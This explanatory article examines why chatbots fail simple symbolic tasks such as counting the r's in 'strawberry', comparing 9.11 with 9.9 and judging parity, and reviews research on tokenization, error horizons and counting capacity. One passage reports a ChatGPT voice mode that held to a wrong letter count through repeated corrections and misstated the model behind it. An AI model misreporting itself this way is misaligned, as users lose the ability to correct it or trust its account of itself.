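# Why chatbots get simple symbolic questions wrong, and what the errors say about their reliability

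## Which simple questions do chatbots get wrong, and how do they produce an answer?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. These models can write working software and explain advanced mathematics, but they sometimes give confident, well-written wrong answers to questions a child could work out with pencil and paper. Three such questions have drawn attention since 2024.

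The best-known question is how many r's there are in "strawberry", and the correct answer is three. By June 2024 ChatGPT was answering two often enough that a user of OpenAI's developer forum filed a bug report, *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*, with steps to reproduce the error and a severity rating of "medium". Another user, w_c_online (2024), confirmed the error there on 19 June. In August the question spread across social media. The blogger legoktm (2024), in *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*, discussed a conversation circulating on Mastodon in which ChatGPT counted one r in "straw" and two in "berry", added them to get three, and still concluded that the whole word had only two. At the end of the month, the linguistics blog Language Log collected more examples in *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), including a complaint from the novelist John Scalzi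 that a chatbot could be persuaded to give the right number but would give the wrong one again when asked in the same conversation.

By then TechCrunch and Inc had also picked up the story. An unreleased OpenAI project code-named Strawberry helped it spread. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) calls that name intentional, but OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by the software developer Willison (2024), said that the company had picked a random word and that, as far as anyone there knew, the match was a coincidence.

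The question of whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9 came from a television singing contest. According to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024), a Chinese singer won 13.8% of an online vote in July 2024 and an American rival won 13.11%, and some viewers claimed that the second figure was larger. Someone suggested asking a chatbot, and the answers were mixed. The test went viral after Bill Yuchen Lin of the Allen Institute and Riley Goodside of Scale AI posted about it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both chose 9.11. Goodside said he did not want to disparage the models. In his view, developers had reduced older faults such as bad arithmetic so much that the remaining errors were "newly shocking to users".

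The third question looks more artificial. Parity means whether the number of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s is even or odd. The string 11000 contains two 1s, so its parity is even. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave it as odd, although the model can program complex simulations of fluid flow.

Each of the three questions fits on one line, needs no specialist knowledge, and has a single right answer that anyone can check in seconds. The wording of the replies shows no doubt. For example, when a user of OpenAI's forum asked GPT-4o mini the decimal question, the model replied in part, "The comparison is straightforward because 9.11 is numerically higher than 9.9." The reply is recorded in the thread *GPt 4o mini is dummber than you can think*.

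Hardly anyone who asks chatbots these questions wants to know the answer. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, argues that people ask them to get a wrong answer they can talk about, and that a correct one would disappoint them. People also share the failures and forget the successes, so a viral screenshot proves that an error can happen but is almost no evidence of how often it does.

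### Four kinds of failure

Counting questions ask how many items there are, such as letters in a word or entries in a list. Chatbots get them wrong for words other than "strawberry". In May 2026, Silberling (2026) reported in *Why Google's AI can't spell Google (or anything else)* that Google's AI Overview, the generated answer at the top of a search page, counted two p's in "Google" and two d's in "journalism", which it spelled j-o-u-r-n-a-d-i-s-m.

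Chatbots can make mistakes in ordinary arithmetic and in comparing numbers such as 9.11 and 9.9. In Sato's tests, GPT-5.2 gave 127 × 82 as 10,314, which is 100 too low.

Other questions require tracking a state, which means keeping one fact up to date while reading a string from left to right. For parity, the fact is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and it flips at every 1. In the string 11000, the count starts even, becomes odd at the first 1 and even again at the second, and stays even through the three 0s. For brackets, the fact is how many remain open. Each opening bracket adds one and each closing bracket subtracts one, and the string balances if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. GPT-5.2 accepted a string of eleven brackets as balanced, although an odd number of brackets can never balance.

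Finally, some questions resemble a better-known one. By November 2025 the leading models answered the direct strawberry question correctly, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), although Dataconomy's *GPT 5.2 still counts two Rs in strawberry* (2025) reported the old error in a new model a month later. Small changes to the question still produced mistakes. In *How many rs in strawberrry*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users tried the word with an extra r, which makes four. GPT-4o answered three, the correct count for the usual spelling. Another reply in the thread spelled the word out letter by letter but left out the extra r, and also answered three. This group also includes the "unpuzzle", a well-known puzzle edited slightly so that its answer is obvious.

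The groups overlap. For example, "strawberrry" is both a counting question and a lookalike. The grouping is based on what the questions ask for and doesn't show whether the errors have one cause or several.

### From a question to an answer

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are often parts of words. The model receives each token as one unit, identified by its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that a vocabulary typically has between 50,000 and 200,000 entries.

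Developers usually compile this list with byte-pair encoding. *Tokenization*, by leerob, briefly describes the method. It starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, the basic unit of computer storage. It then finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a large body of text, adds the pair to the list as a new token, and repeats this until the list reaches its planned size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rarer ones stay in pieces. Because the method chooses pairs only by frequency, the pieces may not match syllables, prefixes or other units a reader would recognise.

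GPT-4's tokenizer, which Willison identifies as cl100k_base, splits "strawberry", typed on its own, into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives these pieces as the numbers 496, 675 and 15717, as legoktm showed with OpenAI's public tokenizer tool. Other tokenizers split words differently. Dataconomy reported that by December 2025 OpenAI's tool was returning "st", "raw" and "berry". *How Long is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared tokenizers from many developers and found that they split "antidisestablishmentarianism" into anywhere from four to nine pieces. The split also depends on the surrounding text. According to leerob, GPT-4's tokenizer breaks "unbelievable" into three tokens when it stands alone but keeps it as one token when a space precedes it, as in the middle of a sentence. The split a tool shows for a lone word may therefore differ from the split in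 a real question.

The model next looks up an embedding for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer changes every token's list according to the tokens around it. Barolo gives the example of the word "bank", which enters the network with the same numbers every time but comes out with very different ones depending on whether the sentence is about a river or a deposit. One run of the network, from the input to the choice of the next token, is called a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, so a hard question gets no more of them per token than an easy one.

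At the end of the pass, the model has a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. The software can always take the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding, or it can draw at random, with more probable tokens chosen more often. Random draws explain why repeating a question can produce different answers. One reader of the Language Log post found the right count of r's in one of Gemini's several drafts. The reader then ran the question again and got "two" in every draft.

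The chatbot adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Sato illustrates this with 28 × 43, assuming each digit is one token. The first pass produces 1, the second 2, the third 0 and the fourth 4, giving 1204. The leading 1 is therefore fixed before the network produces any of the later digits.

A chatbot writes everything this way, but how much it writes before the answer can vary. In Sato's multiplication tests, the instruction was "Answer with only the integer", which leaves no room for working, so the first token after the question is already part of the answer.

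Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Each step becomes part of the input for later passes, so the model can use it to produce the rest of its response. A user in the strawberry bug thread asked GPT-4o to spell the word and add one to a counter at each r. GPT-4o counted to three, but then said three was incorrect because it differed from the "expected" number. It returned to the right answer only after another prompt.

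Reasoning models are trained to write out long reasoning of this sort without being asked, and they often have a setting that turns it on or off. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early one. When most models were still answering "2" to the strawberry question, o1-preview took about 22 seconds and answered "3", according to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations*. This reasoning can be roundabout. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) reproduces an example in which a reasoning model locates the r's at positions 3, 8 and 9, then writes, "But I must be wrong because I remember strawberry having two Rs". It recounts several times before settling on three.

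A chatbot can also use a tool call, which is a request by the model to an outside program such as a calculator or a code interpreter. The model writes the request as text, the surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its reply. legoktm told ChatGPT to write and run a Python program for the strawberry question. The short program converted the word to lower case, counted the r's and returned three. In August 2024, though, the user had to know to ask for a program.

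According to The Star, the Chinese chatbots that were asked the decimal question in July 2024 used all of these routes. ByteDance's Doubao answered directly and correctly, adding that $9.90 is clearly more money than $9.11. Baidu's Ernie Bot wrote six steps before answering, and Alibaba's Qwen called a Python interpreter. However, the news site TechNode, summarising a test by the Chinese outlet Yicai, lists Doubao among the chatbots confused by the question. Both reports may well be accurate, since a chatbot's answer can vary from one try to the next.

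### The model and the product

A chatbot's name refers to a product, which contains more than a model. The company may add standing instructions that the user never sees. It may also supply tools, or offer several models and let software choose among them. An error by the product can therefore come from a different model from the one people have in mind.

A video that went viral in September 2026 shows how easily users can be confused about which model is answering them. A content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen". It answered three and kept to that answer through repeated corrections, even while spelling out a word with four. The chatbot had also said it ran on GPT-6, then OpenAI's newest generation. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee told Husk the voice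 mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can delegate a question to a stronger model but had not done so in this case. When Husk asked why a user's objection did not trigger the handover, the employee conceded that this was a "good point".

So the video is evidence about a product in everyday use, but only weak evidence about GPT-6. Sato, by contrast, wanted to measure what GPT-5.2 can do by itself, and so sent it short prompts through OpenAI's programming interface without external tools. A user with a code interpreter switched on might never see the same mistakes, if the model uses it.

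## How often do recent models fail on simple questions?

Researchers measure how often a model makes such mistakes by asking it hundreds or thousands of questions of the same kind, usually in order of size, and recording which ones it gets wrong.

Sato, of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, gave GPT-5.2 every possible question of the smallest size, then every question of the next size, and so on until the model made a mistake. He was measuring what he calls the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model, given a fixed prompt, answers every question correctly.

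The formal definition starts by fixing the model, the type of problem and the wording of the prompt. Let Bₙ be the set of all problems of size n, and let Tₙ be the set of all problems of size n or smaller. Let C be the set of problems that the model answers correctly under greedy decoding. Then:

zero-error horizon = max { n : Tₙ ⊆ C }

The horizon is the largest n for which the model answers every problem in Tₙ correctly. At size n + 1, it gets at least one problem wrong.

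The measure of size depends on the task. For parity and brackets, it is the length of the string. For multiplication, it is the larger of the two numbers, so 127 × 82 has size 127. Sato also tested graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines, and the task is to find the smallest number of colours needed so that no two joined points share a colour. Size here is the number of points.

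| Task | GPT-5.2's horizon | First failure | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Parity | 4 | 11000 | even | odd |
| Balanced brackets | 10 | five opening brackets, then six closing ones | not balanced | balanced |
| Graph colouring | 4 | five points, with lines 1–2, 1–4, 1–5 and 2–3 | 2 | 3 |

The graph in the last row needs only two colours, because points 1 and 3 can be red and the other three blue.

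These horizons represent very different amounts of success. To reach 126 in multiplication, GPT-5.2 had to get 15,876 products right. The bracket horizon covers all 2,046 strings of up to ten brackets, although a program that always answered "not balanced" would be right on all but 64 of them. The parity horizon of 4 covers only 30 strings. GPT-5.2 got at least one of the 32 strings of length five wrong, but the horizon does not show how many.

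GPT-5.2 can write out its reasoning before it answers, so it matters which reasoning setting Sato used. The request he describes includes the model's name, an instruction to answer with only the integer, and the problem, but no reasoning setting, so the default applies. That default is "none" according to both OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*, and its model page, *GPT-5.2*, which also lists four higher settings. The horizons therefore most likely describe GPT-5.2 answering without written reasoning.

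Turning reasoning on did not reliably fix the bracket question. In January 2026, Sato tried the question on GPT-5.2 Thinking through the web interface, and the model often answered wrongly that the string was balanced. He gives no count of these attempts, so they are weaker evidence than the tests behind the table.

### What an accuracy score can hide

Most evaluations report accuracy, the share of test questions a model answers correctly. Sato compared accuracy with the horizon in Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba that anyone can download. The models come in several sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers a network learns in training.

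The versions with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters both scored 98.6% on the 9,801 products from 1 × 1 to 99 × 99, with 140 and 141 errors respectively. But the smaller model's horizon was 33, and the larger model's was 42. The smaller model first failed on 34 × 29, which it gave as 1,006 instead of 986. On products of numbers up to 42, the larger model made no errors and the smaller made at least one, a difference the accuracy scores don't show.

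Accuracy also depends on the range of questions the tester chooses. On products up to 20 × 20, or even 50 × 50, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 looks nearly as good as the 72-billion one. On the full range up to 99 × 99, its accuracy falls to 93.2%. A developer who wanted to advertise the small model could report only the results for a smaller range. Testers can't choose the range this way when they measure the horizon, because the test ends where the model first fails.

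The horizon is a very demanding measure. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each product wrong, regardless of the numbers. Its accuracy would be about 99.9%. There are n² products up to size n, so the chance of getting them all right is 0.999 to the power n², which falls below one half at n = 27. The model's horizon would therefore typically be only about 26. GPT-5.2's horizon of 126 implies either a far lower error rate or errors concentrated among larger numbers.

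The same strictness makes the horizon unstable. In Sato's example, one model has a horizon of 100, but a slightly different version that gets a single problem of size 10 wrong has a horizon of 9. He regards this instability as acceptable in an alarm, which should react to rare failures, but it makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

The horizon also changes with the prompt. Sato measured the Qwen2.5 models with five wordings of the multiplication question. The 32-billion-parameter model had a horizon of 33 with four of them, but 46 with the one that began "You are a calculator." With that prompt it overtook the 72-billion model, which reached only 40. The 14-billion model's horizon ranged from 26 to 43. For safety-critical uses, Sato recommends measuring with several prompts and using the lowest result. Each of GPT-5.2's horizons was measured with a single prompt, so a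 different wording could raise or lower it.

### Easy tasks made longer

A horizon marks the first error but doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls after that. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, measured this decline on tasks they could lengthen without making any step harder. They ran the counting and logic tasks on seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the scores describe an earlier generation.

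In the word-counting task, a model had to count how often each word in a list occurred in a paragraph. The researchers generally used 20 random problems for each setting and ran each problem five times. They reported pass@5 scores, which by the usual definition count a problem as solved if at least one of the five answers is right. A user who asks only once should therefore expect somewhat worse results.

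When the models had to count a single word in a short paragraph, all seven scored at least 95%. With six words and a paragraph about three times as long, o1 still scored 95%, but the other six scored between 0% and 40%. o1 also fell below 40% when it had to count three or more words in paragraphs over ten times longer than that.

Counting a single letter in a paragraph was much harder than counting a single word. o1 scored 100% on the lengths tested, but none of the other six models exceeded 30%, even with five attempts.

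One of the logic tasks used formulas built from true-or-false statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "implies". Each question gave four ways of assigning true and false to the statements, and the model had to pick the one that made the whole formula true. The researchers made the formulas longer by increasing their depth, the number of levels of nested operations. At depth 4, o1 was right at least 98% of the time. At depth 8 it scored between 73% and 80%, depending on how many different statements the formula used, and at depth 12 between 35% and 43%. All seven models scored between 17% and 43% at depth 12, compared with 25% for random guessing.

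Accuracy fell less sharply when the models had to choose the correct negation of a formula from four options. Four of the seven still scored at least 75% at depth 12 when the formulas used single letters as names. R1's accuracy rose from 15% at depth 4 to 82% at depth 12. Formula length cannot explain that rise, and each setting had so few problems that any single percentage is weak evidence.

Malek and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate in long tasks, where each step is no harder than in a short task but the model has more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. The researchers also saw models take shortcuts. In the logic tasks, for example, models looked for quick ways to rule out answers instead of working through the formula, a method that helps only when the formula is small.

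### How far can models count?

The largest and most recent set of tests uses an even simpler task, counting identical items. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models sequences such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many times "a" occurs. They told the models to return only one integer and did not allow tool calls.

The researchers asked about a sequence of one item, then two, then three, and continued until the model was clearly past its limit. Most models went through this once. The researchers generally tested models that had a written reasoning setting with it both on and off, for a total of 296 measurements.

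From each record of right and wrong answers they calculated a counting capacity, the sequence length up to which a model returns the exact number of identical items more often than not. To find it, they try every place where the record could be cut in two. Suppose a cut leaves n₁ lengths below it, with c₁ right answers, and n₂ lengths above it, with c₂ right answers. The rates of right answers are then p₁ = c₁/n₁ and p₂ = c₂/n₂. The best cut is the one that makes the observed record most probable, which means the one with the highest value of:

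c₁ ln p₁ + (n₁ − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n₂ − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

The method considers only cuts where p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it. Without this condition, it might pick the point where a model drops from 100% to 95% accuracy, where the model is less reliable but can still count. The method also reports a limit only if two rates fit the record clearly better than one.

The median capacity was 50 items. The highest was 627, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on, and the newer Claude Fable 5 reached 317. No model reached the test's ceiling of 3,000. In some measurements, the model reached its output limit before its count failed, so Dai and Fan give only a minimum capacity. Across the 77 models they could compare with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero.

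Newer models did not always count further than older ones from the same company. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 618 items, but Opus 4.7 reached 158 and Opus 5 reached 179. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 208, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol reached 94. The median count rose from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, although the 2023 group has only four models. Over the same period, the median amount of text a model could accept at once grew about 80-fold.

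Accuracy falls abruptly as sequences get longer. Claude Fable 5 was right on nearly every sequence up to just over 310 items, but by 345 it was wrong at least 80% of the time. In the models that the researchers tested repeatedly, the fall from 80% accuracy to 20% typically spanned a range of lengths equal to about a tenth of the model's capacity.

If a model had the same small chance of losing count at every item, its accuracy would decline slowly, falling from 80% to 20% over a range about twice its capacity. For a model with a capacity of 300, that range would be about 600 items, whereas the measured pattern would suggest about 30. A steady accumulation of slips therefore does not fit the counting of identical items, though it may still explain part of the decline that Malek and colleagues found in word counting and logic.

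### What the wrong counts look like

Dai and Fan found that wrong answers follow patterns once a sequence exceeds a model's capacity. Some are off by a constant amount. Many of these miss by one to five items, and the larger misses cluster around 50 and 100. Other answers look more like guesses, because the model keeps returning the same round number as the sequence gets longer.

When Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash miscounted, its answer was often exactly 100 too low. In one test, this was true of 32 of its 47 wrong answers on sequences beyond its capacity. To check whether the model knew the right number but wrote the digits incorrectly, the researchers asked it to answer in words. It made the same error, giving "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297 items. When asked for only the last digit of the count, it was right 233 times out of 240, on sequences of up to 479 items. So the model often kept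 track of the last digit well beyond the length at which its full counts started to come out 100 too low. Gemini 3.7 Flash reasons before it answers, and the error may have occurred during that reasoning.

Other models fail differently, even on short lists. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) compared several downloadable models on identical prompts, with lists of 10 to 15 items. Four of them, including Google's Gemma 27B and two sizes of Qwen, were right 24 to 40 percentage points more often on lists with an even number of items than on those with an odd number. The Allen Institute's OLMo showed no reliable difference, and Meta's Llama 70B did better on odd-numbered lists. When OLMo and Llama were wrong, they almost always undercounted, while one of the Qwen models overcounted about as often as it undercounted. A list of 11 items may therefore be harder than a list of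 12 for one model and easier for another.

The choice of symbols matters too, though it would barely affect a person counting with a pencil. Dai and Fan varied the items and the separator between them. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 a's separated by commas, but only 19 when the separator was the section sign, §. With the same change, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 370 to 42, and Gemini 3.7 Flash only from 351 to 349. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick could count 55 items when each was "a", but only 5 when each was "aa".

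The ranking of the models mostly held when the symbols changed. Across 16 models and 11 combinations of item and separator, the choice of model accounted for about 77% of the variation in capacity (measured on a logarithmic scale), and the choice of symbols for about 6%. The rest came from symbols affecting some models differently than others and from differences between repeated runs. Among six downloadable models with similar capacities, the choice of model accounted for 39% and the choice of symbols for 30%, so changing the symbols could easily reorder such a group.

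Results also varied between runs of the same test. Five runs on Gemini 3.7 Flash gave capacities from 290 to 394. Part of the reason is that the researchers could not switch off random sampling for 33 of the 205 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family, so each answer was a single draw. Dai and Fan do not treat a difference of 20 to 30% between two models as meaningful. The gap between 94 items for GPT-5.6 Sol and 317 for Claude Fable 5 is much too large to dismiss.

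Together, a model's capacity and its particular wrong answers were regular enough to identify it. Dai and Fan used this to check a company that resold access to well-known models. They scanned eight of the Claude names it advertised, and all eight gave nearly the same answers, with the same errors at the same lengths. The company later confirmed that one model was behind all of its Claude names, so anyone who tested "Claude Sonnet 5" through this reseller would have gotten results for a different model.

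### First errors and majority boundaries

The zero-error horizon and the counting capacity can be far apart, because a model's first mistake was usually an isolated slip and it went on counting correctly at longer lengths. In 284 of the 296 counting measurements, the model gave at least one exact answer at a length beyond its first mistake. Claude Fable 5 made a few such slips below its capacity of 317.

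Dai and Fan decided against using the first error for this reason. They also point out that it depends on how many lengths one tests, because testing more can lower the length at which the first error appears but never raise it. Sato partly avoids this by testing every problem of each size, but a model whose answers vary might still pass a question once and fail it the next time.

The horizon is the better guide when a single wrong answer could do serious damage, because it shows how small a problem can be and still go wrong. The majority boundary is better for finding the limit of an ability, because one unlucky slip should not decide the result. A model with a counting capacity of 317 may still give a wrong answer at 200, and a model with a parity horizon of 4 may still usually be right on five digits.

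With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 could count about 113 identical letters before errors became the norm, yet it misjudged whether 11000 contains an even or odd number of 1s. For parity, the model has to pick out the 1s and ignore the 0s, while in the counting test it counts every item. That difference may matter a great deal. When Dai and Fan mixed other items into the sequence, six downloadable models answering immediately were right only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts they handled easily when all the items were identical. Words also mix different letters, so capacities measured on rows of identical a's probably overstate how well a model can count the r's in a word or the 1s in a string.

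The newest models in Dai and Fan's catalogue include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The catalogue has no results for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Older models' scores are a poor guide to how far these three can count, because counting capacity within a family fell by more than half between some releases and rose between others.

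## Why do models miscount letters and items in a list?

The usual explanation for miscounted letters is that models receive text as tokens, not individual letters. A person reading "strawberry" sees all ten letters, but GPT-4 receives three token numbers. Nothing about the last number, 15717, shows that it stands for "berry" or that "berry" contains two r's. A model can count those r's only if it learned the spelling of each token in training, and ordinary text contains few examples because writers rarely spell out common words. Barolo therefore uses the strawberry error to introduce tokens to researchers.

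If tokens are the main cause, a model that receives letters should count them much more accurately than one that receives tokens. Models that receive tokens should also count the words in a list much more accurately than the letters in a word, because they don't need to know how a word is spelled to count it.

### Models that receive letters

The most direct test is to train two models that differ mainly in their input. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models from scratch on about the same amount of text, at five sizes from 200 million to 3 billion parameters. One model in each pair used a tokenizer with 49,152 entries, while the other received one byte at a time, which in English text means one letter. Both then had further training that included some letter exercises.

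The researchers tested the models on the tasks from *CUTE* (2024), which ask a model to spell words and to insert, delete, replace or swap letters. The test also has versions with random strings, and versions in which the model edits whole words in a sentence. These are the results for the largest pair, as percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Token model, real words | Token model, random strings | Byte model, real words |
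|---|---|---|---|
| Spell out the word | 81.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Insert a letter | 31.5 | 95.1 | 99.8 |
| Delete a letter | 41.1 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Swap two letters | 18.0 | 89.5 | 100.0 |

The token model had clearly learned how to swap. It correctly swapped letters in random strings 89.5% of the time and whole words in a sentence 98.8% of the time, but letters in real words only 18% of the time. Most random strings, unlike familiar words, are split into short tokens before they reach the model. The token model therefore failed mainly on words whose letters were combined into longer tokens, while the byte model hardly failed on the same words, which is the strongest evidence for the token explanation.

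The comparison has two weaknesses. The byte model also did several times as much computation on the same text, because a token in this study covered about four and a half bytes on average, and CUTE has no counting task.

Byte-level models had less of an advantage in other comparisons. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) also found a clear advantage for bytes on CUTE, but no clear winner on general tests. In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a token model with 7.5 billion parameters spelled 91.5% of words correctly, compared with 97.3% for a byte-level model. Both were poor at editing letters. The byte-level model got only 22.3% of letter deletions and 1.9% of letter swaps right, so access to individual letters was not enough for it to edit them reliably.

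Practice also seems to matter. *Bolmo* (2025) found that, in a short training run, its byte-level models learned which letters words contain only if the training data included spelling and editing exercises. These exercises made up only about 0.04% of the data. The byte-level Bolmo scored 78.6% on the CUTE benchmark, while Olmo 3, an ordinary token model, scored 56.9%. With further training and the same tokenizer, Olmo 3 reached 72.9%, about three quarters of Bolmo's gain over the original Olmo 3.

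### A table of letter counts would be enough

Counting needs less information than spelling or editing. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, shows this with a short proof. Suppose a word consists of the tokens z₁, z₂, …, zₙ. Then for any letter:

count in the word = count in z₁ + count in z₂ + … + count in zₙ

Each occurrence of a letter falls inside exactly one token, so adding up the letter's count in each token gives the correct total. GPT-4 splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", which contain one, zero and two r's, for a total of three.

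A vocabulary is finite, so a table could hold the number of times each letter occurs in each token. For 100,000 tokens and 26 letters, the table would have 2.6 million entries, most of them zero, which is small compared with the billions of parameters in a modern model. To count a letter in a word, the model would need only that letter's count for each token and a way to add the counts, not the order of the letters.

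Boman's proof shows that tokens don't make letter counting impossible. It doesn't show whether any model has learned a table of the letter counts for each token, and Boman reports no experiments. A model could miscount because its table is wrong, because it fails to add up the entries, or because it fails to turn the sum into an answer.

### What predicts a wrong letter count

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) looked for properties of words that correlate with wrong answers. They took 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a large body of text, with equal numbers of each length. They then asked seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Meta's Llama, questions about the strings, using a prompt that allowed only a number as the reply. The models correctly counted how often a given letter occurs 77.3% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 89.5% of the time.

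The researchers then calculated the correlation between accuracy and each property. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value here means accuracy falls as the property increases.

| Property | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| True count of the letter | −0.31 | −0.34 |
| Length of the word | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| Average letters per token | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 | 0.01 |

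The number of tokens made almost no difference to accuracy. The true count was the best predictor, with accuracy tending to be lower at higher counts, but the correlation of −0.31 accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in correctness, and one of the Llama models showed almost no correlation. Part of the effect may also come from guessing, because the models tended to count too low, and a model biased towards small numbers will be right more often when the true number is small.

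Tokens mattered more when the models had to find a letter's position. They located the first occurrence of a letter only 43.6% of the time and the last occurrence 32.4% of the time. For GPT-4o, the best predictor of an error in both tasks was the length of the token that contained the letter, with correlations of about −0.25. This fits Boman's argument. To count a letter, a model needs only one number per token, but to locate it, the model also needs to know the order of the letters inside the token, and a longer token has more letters whose order it must learn.

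CharBench can't show how much tokenization hurts counting overall, because the models received every word as tokens. It compares words split into smaller tokens with words split into larger ones, so its correlations would not show an effect that made counting equally harder in all words.

### Giving single letters to a trained model

A tokenizer's vocabulary also contains single letters, so researchers can bypass the usual split and give a model "strawberry" as ten one-letter tokens. Boman considers this a better test than typing the word with spaces or dashes between the letters, because the text stays the same.

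Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested letter counting on 500 English words. When the words were written normally, GPT-4o counted correctly 82.4% of the time, and eight downloadable models were right between 27.2% and 60.8% of the time. Neither separating the letters with dashes, spaces or commas nor forcing the tokenizer to produce single letters brought a general improvement, and some models got worse. Xu and Ma conclude that tokenization does not cause the errors.

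Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, did find a modest improvement. They tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 1,001 strings of 5 to 10 characters that each form a single token in its vocabulary. The model counted the most common letter correctly 66.5% of the time when it received each string as one token, and 73.5% of the time when it received single letters. Splitting the strings into letters therefore removed about a fifth of the errors. The 66.5% accuracy suggests that the model had learned something about the spelling of its tokens, although it could have guessed some of the counts because they were small.

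Giving models words as single letters did not always help. In the same study, it lowered Llama's score on the full CUTE test from 68.0% to 52.7%. One likely reason is that the model had almost never received words in this form during training. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that such a model rebuilds representations of whole words from the letters and relies on those to understand the text. Its later layers may therefore work with much the same representations as they would if the model had received ordinary tokens.

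Xu and Ma's test doesn't fully support their conclusion. It shows only that giving separate letters to a model trained on tokens isn't enough to make it count well. A model trained on letters from the start might do better, since Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such training helps a great deal with other letter tasks.

Xu and Ma also tested two rival explanations. One was that models have had too little training with individual letters. The researchers spelled out film reviews and other short texts letter by letter and asked the models to judge their sentiment. Accuracy dropped only slightly, which they took as proof that the models can reason about letters. But a model could pass this test just by turning the letters back into words.

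Another of their experiments suggests that practice does matter. Training Llama 3 on letter-counting examples raised its accuracy on new words from 34.6% to 70.4%. The examples contained written reasoning, so the model may have learned to work through a word as well as to recall its letters.

The other explanation came from a theoretical result that the length of a network's embeddings limits how well it can count when there are many different letters. Xu and Ma kept word length constant, varied the number of different letters, and found no clear effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3. When they varied word length instead, accuracy fell once words were longer than about ten letters.

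### Looking for the count inside the network

Tests of this kind compare only questions and answers. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens in between. They studied 12 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Half were base models, which had only learned to continue text, and half had been trained further to follow instructions.

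The researchers gave each model 10,000 unfinished sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as its answer, so the model had to count in a single forward pass. The correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so a program that always gave the same one would be right 33% of the time.

The base models did little better than that. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to almost everything, while the Llama models spread their answers nearly evenly over the three numbers. The instruction-trained models mostly alternated between 1 and 2 and scored around 40%. Always answering "1" works better on ordinary words, where most letters occur only once. This may be one reason Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, scored 71.7% on counting in CharBench, which balanced word lengths but not answers.

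To find out whether the correct count was present inside the models, Datta and colleagues used probes. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. For the letter r, the researchers collected up to 1,000 words for each possible number of r's, ran them through the model and recorded the list of numbers at a chosen layer. They then trained the probe to predict the count from that list:

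z = Wh

Here h is the list of numbers, W is a table of weights that the probe learns, and z contains one score for each possible count. The probe picks the count with the highest score. It can only weight the numbers and add them up, so it can succeed only if the network already holds the information in a fairly simple form. The researchers tested each probe on words outside its training set, so it could not succeed by memorising them.

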